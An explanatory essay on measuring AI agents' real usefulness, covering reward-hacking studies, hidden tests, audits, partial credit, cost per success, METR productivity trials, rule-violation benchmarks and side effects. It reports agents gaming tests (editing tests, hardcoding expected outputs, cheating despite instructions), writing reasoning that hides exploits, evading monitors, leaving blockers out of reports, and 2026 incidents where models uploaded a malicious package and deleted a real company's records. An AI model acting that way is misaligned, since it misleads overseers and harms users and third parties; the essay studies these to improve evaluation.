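The example also shows the limits of the theorem. The loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, and a developer who stopped training partway would get the best possible outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to guarantee an improvement. One is for the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is for people to keep changing the measure so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This second method works only if the system changes the world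 slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources.

The model assumes that the system measures the included attributes correctly, but rewards can also be wrong about what they include, and even a small error can change the best policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the reward function also gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate step. The best policy under that function is to stay at the intermediate step forever, because the real goal gives a larger reward but only rarely.

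### Score inflation in schools

When schools are under pressure to raise test scores, scores can rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject. Education researchers call this *score inflation*. Daniel Koretz, a leading researcher on the subject, looked for it by giving pupils a test their teachers had not prepared them for. In a 1991 study, he and his colleagues examined an American school district that had replaced one standardised maths test with another. Scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, and the pupils scored about half a year lower on it than on the new one. The district's pupils had become better at whichever test their schools were using.

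Scores can become inflated without cheating. A test samples only part of a subject, and teachers who know which topics and question formats usually appear can spend more time on those, as the bonus model predicts. Some teachers do cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

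### Reward hacking in AI models

*Reward hacking* is when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the checker or the task's set-up instead of doing what the user wanted. For example, a coding agent might change the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks. On a second collection, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies roughly 30% of runs, and the model reward hacked in every run of one task. A possible reason is that the model could read the entire scoring function in the second collection.

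Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of these cases. After o3 wrote a plan to fake the result of one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time. On another task, instructions not to cheat barely reduced the behaviour. People who did the same tasks for cash bonuses had a similar incentive, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

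In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured reward hacking without having to judge each case. They altered the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicts with another. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. Any agent that passed must therefore have broken the instructions.

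GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks altered to include one wrong expected answer, and 54% of those altered to include two openly conflicting tests. An honest solution would fail these altered tests. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. The difference may be partly because agents had more tools in the SWE-bench version and could edit the test files. These percentages don't show how often a model cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass.

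Results from 2026 vary just as widely:

- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in between 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero).
- *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Of the seven agents tested, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 least often (20.8%). A prompt about keeping results valid lowered the average by only six points.
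- On impossible coding problems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% with a prompt against it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's evaluations. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time.

The first two results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. Within *BAITBENCH*, rates ranged from 16.3% on one type of task to 82.5% on another. The highest rates came from tasks in which the training data overlapped with the test data. Human researchers sometimes overlook such overlaps, so some of these cases may be due to carelessness. A model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks, though rates for different models on the same tasks are easier to compare.

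### Effects outside the rewarded task

Training on a flawed checker may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained four openly available models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them, but all four still learned to use them under most training settings.

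The wider effects were inconsistent. In this version, most models misbehaved more often in two of the tests than models trained the same way with the loopholes closed, but the largest model barely changed. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents instead. One model's overall misalignment rate reached 12.8%, largely because it misbehaved 65% of the time in a single test about framing a colleague. For two of the four models, reading the documents raised the overall rate before the coding training began, so reward hacking was not the only possible cause. The experiments show that the side effect can occur outside Anthropic, but not that it usually does.

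### Hidden tests

The most direct remedy is to score the work with tests the agent has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might join tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The written description requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets of tests.

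Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. Large gaps were more common in larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. One agent's supposed compiler was really a long table of memorised test inputs, which is hard to excuse, but a database whose features fail in combination may just have a bug. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking spreads during training, also separates hacks from bugs, counting a program as a hack only if a monitor finds signs of hacking in the code.

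The distinction between bugs and cheating may explain an apparent conflict over whether stronger models cheat more. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that greater optimisation power finds new flaws in almost any reward, and more capable models generally cheated more in the *ImpossibleBench* experiments. In *SpecBench*, however, stronger models had smaller gaps. Both can be true, because a stronger model writes fewer bugs but is also better at getting past tests it cannot pass honestly. The gap matters to users whether it comes from bugs or cheating, since the program doesn't work.

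Hidden tests would have exposed the loss in the earlier example. If they passed 20% of wrong programs from both groups, the scores would be 55% without the assistant and 51.5% with it.

The main drawback of hidden tests is the extra work. *SpecBench* has an average of 93 hidden tests per task, on top of 59 visible ones, and each task needs a reference program that passes them all. Hidden tests can also reject good work for breaking rules that nobody stated, as the `get_annotation` test did. Agents also lose useful feedback if they can't see any tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the ordinary tasks fell too. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance, though it left other ways to cheat.

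Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who keeps picking the model version that scores best on them is selecting for passing those tests too, even if the model never sees them.

### Tests written after the work

No one can leak or memorise tests that are written after the work is finished. Koretz's second maths test worked similarly, since teachers had not prepared pupils for it. New tests catch answers fitted to the old ones, but they can miss wrong work that looks convincing. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote their own tests after receiving each program, and many wrong programs passed them all.

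Someone who reads a program before writing tests for it may check only what the program obviously does. It is safer to write the tests from the original request, without looking at the work, and run the same tests on the results from both groups. Writing new tests for every round of training would take a lot of work, so this method suits an occasional evaluation better than a continuous reward.

### Audits of passing results

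Experts who inspect a random sample of passes can find kinds of false accept that no test was designed to catch. Their time is the main expense, and a small audit will often miss rare cheating. If 0.7% of passes involve reward hacking, a random sample of 100 has about a 50% chance of containing none.

Reviewers can save time by looking first at suspicious results. METR inspected unusually high scores and had a language model flag suspicious runs. In one comparison, the two methods together found five cases of reward hacking. The search for high scores missed two of these, and the language model missed one. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short programs but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Some agents justified a wrong change as preserving compatibility with older code, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

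Developers can also make later audits harder if they penalise the model whenever reviewers catch it cheating. The penalty discourages cheating, but it also rewards cheating that reviewers miss. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the checker instead. A model's written reasoning isn't a dependable guide to whether it cheated, either. In some of the runs by Golechha and colleagues, a model exploited the tests while its reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This happened more often when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

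### Tasks that cannot honestly be passed

Adding a few impossible tasks to an evaluation tests whether an agent will break its instructions to pass. These tasks can be cheap to run, as in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), where 240 attempts at small tasks with one contradictory test cost $20.56.

Good altered tasks are hard to make. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the altered SWE-bench tasks but had to discard 54 of the 348 with one wrong answer and 66 of the 348 with conflicting tests, because the alterations had broken the test files. The original researchers had already removed some faulty tasks.

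Impossible tasks can't show whether an agent is useful, because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score, so evaluators also need to run the original, solvable tasks. The agent also needs an honest way to finish. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested 20,111 agents and instructed them to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

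Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person can reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, and someone has to read the flags.

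## What a pass-or-fail score leaves out: partial results, cost and side effects

An agent that stops to flag a contradictory test may have finished the rest of the job, but it gets the same zero on a pass-or-fail score as an agent that did nothing. The score also leaves out what the attempt cost, how long it took and what else the agent changed. Two assistants with the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in how much they help or harm their users, even if every attempt is scored correctly.

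### Credit for unfinished work

*Partial credit* is a score for a result that meets some of the success criterion but not all of it. To award it, researchers divide a task into *checkpoints*, such as finding the right file or messaging the right person, and give each one points. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, did this for 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where language models played the agent's colleagues. Their formula combines progress with a bonus for finishing:

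$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent with eight of ten points scores 0.4, and one with all ten scores 1, so the last two points raise the score more than the first eight do.

The best agent in the paper, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, this means it earned 48.3% of the points on average (twice 39.3, minus 30.3). Completed tasks earn all their points, so the unfinished ones must have earned only about 26% on average, and few of them can have been close to complete.

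Newer agents get further before they fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests them on long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, which includes no bonus for finishing. The tasks it didn't finish therefore had an average partial score of about 43%.

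The tasks have about 27 checkpoints each, so all-or-nothing scoring is very strict. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would complete only about a quarter of the tasks ($0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$).

The choice of score can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). With 108 tasks, even the larger gap is only five or six tasks and could be due to chance.

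Which score is closer to realised benefit depends on what the user can do with the unfinished result. A simple way to value it is to compare the time needed to finish it with the time needed to do the whole task from scratch. These two examples use invented figures:

| Unfinished result | Points earned | Partial score | Hours from scratch | Hours to finish | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
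| A report with one thin section | 8 of 10 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A payment system that charges cards but loses the orders | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 20 | 22 | 0 |

The report is a usable draft, and a score of 0.40 understates its value. The payment system is useless, because a programmer would take longer to understand and repair it than to write a new one. If the company has already switched it on, it is harmful, because customers have paid for goods that nobody will send. The C++ patch that scored zero on FrontierCode because it handled only the first line of each warning was closer to a usable draft, like the report.

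Evaluators can allow for this by making some checkpoints mandatory. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, failing a mandatory requirement reduces the whole score to zero, so an agent that makes the wrong decision gets no points for good paperwork. Evaluators can also avoid penalising agents that reach the right answer in an unexpected way. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) sometimes credits earlier checkpoints once the final file is correct, even if the agent's log contains no evidence of them.

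A published pass rate may include partly completed tasks. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if the agent earns at least 60% of the score. A payment system that earned six of ten points would pass under that rule but fail under TheAgentCompany's, so the two pass rates aren't comparable.

### The cost of a success

An unsuccessful attempt still costs money. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a user who keeps trying until one succeeds will need $1/p$ attempts on average, so

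$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Compare a strong agent with a cheap one:

| | Strong agent | Cheap agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Success rate | 80% | 25% |
| Cost per success | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Cost per success, with $10 of human checking per attempt | $15.00 | $42.00 |

The cheap agent costs less before checking is counted, but somebody has to check an average of four attempts to get one success from it. With checking included, it costs nearly three times as much. The ranking reverses if checking costs more than about 18 cents per attempt, which is roughly 20 seconds of work at $30 an hour.

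The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent that costs $1 per attempt succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives a cost of $2 per success. But an easy task takes 1.1 attempts on average and a hard one takes ten, so finishing all the tasks costs an average of $5.56 per task. If the agent can't do some of the tasks at all, retrying them adds to the cost without ever finishing them.

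The formula also assumes that failures do no damage and that the user never gives up. Most people would sooner try once and then do the work themselves. If doing it themselves costs $40, the expected cost with the strong agent is

$$\$2 + \$10 + 0.2 \times \$40 = \$20$$

and with the cheap agent it is

$$\$0.50 + \$10 + 0.75 \times \$40 = \$40.50.$$

The strong agent saves $20 per task compared with using no agent. The cheap one loses 50 cents per task, although it succeeds a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing to run.

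Checking can reverse the order in real data too. The table uses the costs and completion rates from *OSWorld 2.0*. The last column adds 15 minutes of checking per attempt at an assumed $50 an hour:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 | $412 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 | $253 |
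| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 | $292 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 | $324 |

MiniMax M3 drops from cheapest to third cheapest. Its $52 figure is very uncertain because it is based on five completed tasks, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $23 to $160. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median task for about $80, so with checking included, none of these models would have been worth using for finished work. This comparison doesn't count the value of half-finished results, and newer models have since scored higher.

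Prices still vary widely among the newest models. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives figures from Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at an average of $26.54 per task, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at $4. The index isn't a success rate, so dividing these costs by it wouldn't give the cost per success. But someone whose tasks both models can do would gain nothing by paying more than six times as much for Fable.

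### METR's trials of time saved

The main resource many users spend is their own time. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. But the developers believed AI had made them faster, and misjudged its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

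That result is now history, since the tools have changed greatly. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
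| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The two later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks so that they wouldn't risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

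For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If she submits only the first eight, the experiment will find no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. That is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have been put off by the pay rather than by anything to do with AI.

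Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Recording time also became harder. If an agent runs for 50 minutes while the developer does other work, and she then spends ten minutes on its result, it isn't clear whether the task took ten minutes or an hour. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the hours being compared did not produce equal results.

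METR is now considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Setting fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also stop them from holding back particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more participants to detect the same effect.

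### From time saved to value gained

Even a perfect measurement of time would not show how much more valuable someone's work had become, because people change what they do when some tasks become cheaper. In May 2026, METR distinguished the time saved on *old tasks*, the work a person would do without AI, from the time saved on *new tasks*, the work they choose once they have it. Under certain assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two:

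$$\text{gain on old tasks} \leq \text{gain in value} \leq \text{gain on new tasks}$$

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

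| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| New tasks: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 | 8 | 50% |

The minimum is 33% because she could keep her old mix of work. That mix now takes six hours, so in eight hours she could do a third more of everything, which would be worth a third more. If she prefers a different mix, it must be worth at least that much to her.

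The same reasoning in reverse gives the maximum. Without AI, her new mix would take 12 hours, so in an eight-hour day she could have done two-thirds of it. She chose her old mix instead, so it must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. The new mix is therefore worth at most one and a half times the old.

The exact gain depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

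The range widens when AI changes the relative times of tasks more. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, METR's three figures become 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks. Reporting only one of the time savings could greatly understate or overstate the gain in value.

The gap between speedup and benefit is largest for work that nobody would have done without AI. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken her 20 hours. That is a 20-fold speedup, but she gains very little if she values the dashboard no more than an hour of her ordinary work. METR calls this kind of work a "Cadillac task".

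The inequality holds only if people know which tasks AI speeds up and use their time to produce the most value. Suppose the engineer believes AI makes pull requests much faster, but each one actually takes her an hour and a quarter with AI instead of an hour. She switches to spending six hours a day on pull requests and two on documents, and completes 4.8 pull requests and two documents. AI reduces her productivity by 11% on the old tasks and 15% on the new ones. The value of her day falls by 23% under the square-root formula, which is outside that range. The first METR trial suggests that such mistakes are plausible.

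METR mentions other ways the inequality can fail. Someone may spend time on AI now to become quicker with it later, so their current choices don't maximise immediate value. It can be hard to say where one task ends and another begins, and an employee may not be trying to maximise what her employer values. None of the three measures includes a later loss of skill at working without AI.

People's choice of tasks also complicates productivity estimates based on chatbot records. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that Anthropic's Claude raises overall productivity by about 17%. They estimated that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time required by 80%. But people bring a chatbot the requests it handles well. A translator might save 80% of the time on the paragraphs she gives Claude and none on those she translates herself, even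 though both belong to the same occupational task. METR therefore thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high.

People report larger gains in speed than in value when asked about both. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. These figures are opinions, and only about 2% of the people invited by email responded. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results about overconfidence, reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

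### Counting a success only if the agent broke no rules

An assistant can finish a task quickly and cheaply while doing things the user would never have allowed. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) adds rules to 375 office tasks on websites for managing code, online sales and customer records. For example, an agent must ask before deleting a customer's record, must not invent a missing bank account number, and must keep a new code repository private even if a user asks for a public one.

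Their main score, *Completion under Policy* (CuP), counts a task only if the agent finished it and broke no rules:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \times \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0]$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$, and $V_t$ is the number of rule violations. The last term is 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 otherwise. An agent that does nothing therefore scores zero, even though it breaks no rules.

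Three agents, all built on GPT-4o, completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule:

| Agent | Completed | Completed with no violation | Share of completions with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |

WebVoyager has the best record in the last column, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to limited ability rather than safer behavior, since it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply. These agents are old, and a more capable one would reach more situations where it could do harm.

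CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although the completion rate hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to handle several constraints at once. But extra rules may just give the agents more opportunities to break one, a simpler explanation that fits the results about as well. With one rule, roughly three-quarters of completions complied (18.2 out of 24.3). If agents had the same chance of obeying each of five rules, they would obey all five about 24% of the time, close to the observed 29%.

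All-or-nothing scoring has the same drawback for rules as for results, because it treats forgetting to ask for confirmation and deleting a customer database as equally serious. When evaluators can estimate the harm, they can subtract it from the value of the result, much as net benefit subtracts false alarms from correct diagnoses. Rule checks can also be wrong. The checker decides whether an agent has asked for permission by comparing its message with a template, so it might fail an agent that asks in different words.

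Other benchmarks also require agents to avoid listed actions. Tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) can include "minefields", actions that make an agent fail even if it achieves everything else. Such lists work well for dangers the evaluators foresaw.

### Damage and omissions outside the success criterion

While doing a task, agents also make changes that the success criterion doesn't cover, called *side effects*. An agent in TheAgentCompany couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it gave another user that colleague's name. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent successfully uploaded a project to a code-hosting site, along with a secret access key left in one of the files. Another, with about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio for an editing task and filled the disk.

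Some behaviour that the benchmark lists as risky is harder to judge. In about a third of 216 runs, agents bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading a web page's internal data instead of clicking through it. A user who wants a form filled in may not mind, as long as the result is right and the agent had permission to see the data. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored warnings about unsaved documents, which is clearly worse.

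Far more serious cases occurred in cybersecurity exercises in 2026. The task was to find a secret piece of text, called a flag, on a target computer. Anthropic's Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In its September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which models broke into real systems.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, and downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. A checker that looked only for the flag would not have recorded any of these actions.

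Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done.

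The exercises asked the models to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would suffer such damage. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in normal use. In a simulated version of the task, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But they did so after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

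An agent can also harm its user by leaving something out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

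Suppose a manager asks for the year's total sales from 12 monthly files, and the June file is missing. One agent adds up the other 11 months and says that June is missing. Another gives the same total without comment. A checker that compares each answer with the correct annual figure fails both. But a manager who knows June is missing can ask a colleague for the file, while one who doesn't know may put a wrong number in the annual report.

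An agent that reports its failures honestly also lowers the cost of each success. If the strong agent in the earlier example always admitted when it had failed, the user wouldn't need to spend $10 checking each attempt, and the cost per success would fall from $15 to $2.50. Most of that saving would disappear if the agent even occasionally left out a failure, because the user couldn't tell which reports to trust.

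Developers can have another model monitor an agent for side effects during ordinary work. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models. Fewer flags may mean better behaviour, but the monitor may also have missed more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the newer Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. One of the monitors Anthropic tried would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

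### Comparing the state before and after

Nobody can list every forbidden side effect in advance. A task usually has a few correct results, but a computer with thousands of files, accounts and connections can go wrong in an enormous number of ways. Someone writing an audio-editing task is thinking about sound levels, not free disk space. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for instance, had not covered an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was real.

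A comparison of the whole environment before and after the task avoids the need to predict each kind of damage. It could work as follows:

1. Save a copy of the files, databases and settings before the agent starts, and another when it finishes.
2. List every difference between the two copies.
3. Remove the changes that the task required.
4. Run the same environment for the same time without the agent, and remove the changes that happen anyway, such as new emails and log entries.
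5. Have a person, or a model that a person has tested, judge whatever remains.

Suppose the task is to rename three invoices. A comparison of the system before and after the task shows three new names, an updated log, a deleted photograph and a changed backup setting. The new names and the log update are expected, but the deleted photograph and the changed setting need an explanation. The comparison reveals the deletion without anyone having to write a rule about photographs in advance.

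τ-bench's database comparison is a simple version of this, and it can be automatic because the database is small and the correct final state is known. On a real computer, many harmless changes will remain after the fourth step, such as temporary files and a browser's history. If reviewers ignore whole categories of change to save time, they may miss damage in one of them.

A comparison also covers only what the evaluators copied. It would find the full disk, but not a secret key that an agent had sent to an outside website, or a malicious package on other people's computers. The final state may also show no trace of an agent reading a private file, or deleting a document and restoring it an hour later, even if a colleague needed the document in the meantime. Evaluators therefore also need a record of the agent's actions, especially messages and uploads that leave the environment.

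Those records are hard to search when there are many of them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found the four known incidents but no others as severe.

Rare damage can also cancel an apparent benefit. If an agent saves $20 on each task but causes $3,000 of damage in one task out of 100, its users lose an average of $10 per task. In an evaluation with 108 tasks, the number in OSWorld 2.0, there would be about a one-in-three chance that no damage occurred. To be 95% confident that the damage rate is below one in 1,000, evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without damage, and a way to recognise it if it occurred.

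## Tasks with no agreed success criterion

It is often unclear what a request was meant to achieve. A tenant might ask an assistant for a letter to get her deposit back. Many different letters would work, so there is no reference answer to compare hers with. Evaluators can easily check whether she gets the money, but that depends on the landlord as well as the letter.

Sometimes the user works out the goal during the conversation. A nurse asks how to move into hospital management. After an hour of questions, she realises that her real problem is working nights, and she leaves with a plan to apply to a day clinic. The conversation would fail a success criterion based on her first message. A criterion based on her last message would be fairer, but the assistant helped to shape that message and could have talked her into the new goal.

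Goals can also conflict. A father wants a used car that is cheap and safe. One costs $6,000 and has a safety rating of 60 out of 100, and another costs $11,000 and has a rating of 85. The second is better if each extra safety point is worth more than $200 to him, and only he can say whether it is. But a third car that costs $12,000 and has a rating of 80 would be a mistake either way, because the second is cheaper and safer.

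Other results take years to appear. A 30-year-old who asks where to put her retirement savings won't know how her choice turned out until her sixties, and even a sensible choice may turn out badly if markets fall. Evaluators can look at early signs, such as the fees she pays, but then they have to assume these predict the outcome.

### How much everyday use can be checked

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model sort about 1.1 million messages by topic. They did not ask whether each result could be checked, but the topics give a rough idea. These are the approximate shares in mid-2025:

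| Topic | Share of messages | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Usually none, though an exam can follow tutoring (10% of all messages) |
| Writing | 24% | Usually none, though the original text limits what a translation can say |
| Seeking information | 24% | A reliable source, except for matters of taste such as recipes |
| Images and other media | 7% | Usually none |
| Technical help | 5% | Tests or a repeated calculation |
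| Self-expression, other and unclear | 11% | Usually none |

If only technical help counts as checkable, about 5% of everyday ChatGPT use has a result that someone could readily check. Counting every request for information raises the share to 29%, and adding tutoring raises it to 39%. The two larger figures are too high, since many product searches have no single right answer and few people take an exam after asking for an explanation. A fair guess is that the true share is less than a third.

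The mix of uses had not changed much by 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information are still the leading uses. Anthropic (2026) found in June that about a sixth of conversations in Claude's chat app and its Cowork agent produced code or other technical work. About a third produced explanations, advice and similar answers, and another third produced documents and other written work.

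Both companies' figures leave out much of the use that is easiest to check. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's one-sixth figure excludes Claude Code. The checkable share of all AI use is therefore higher than the share for chat alone.

Chat users may also be the most likely to start without a settled goal. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. In some of those rounds the user is correcting the assistant's mistakes, but in others the user is probably deciding what to say.

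### The bias from studying only checkable tasks

An assistant that is best at checkable tasks may not be the most useful overall. Suppose that two assistants save their users these amounts of time, and that 30% of requests are checkable:

| | Minutes saved per checkable request | Minutes saved per other request | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 12 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Assistant B | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |

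A would do better in a study of coding and exam questions, but the typical user would be better off with B. A is the better choice only for people who make more than half of their requests about checkable tasks.

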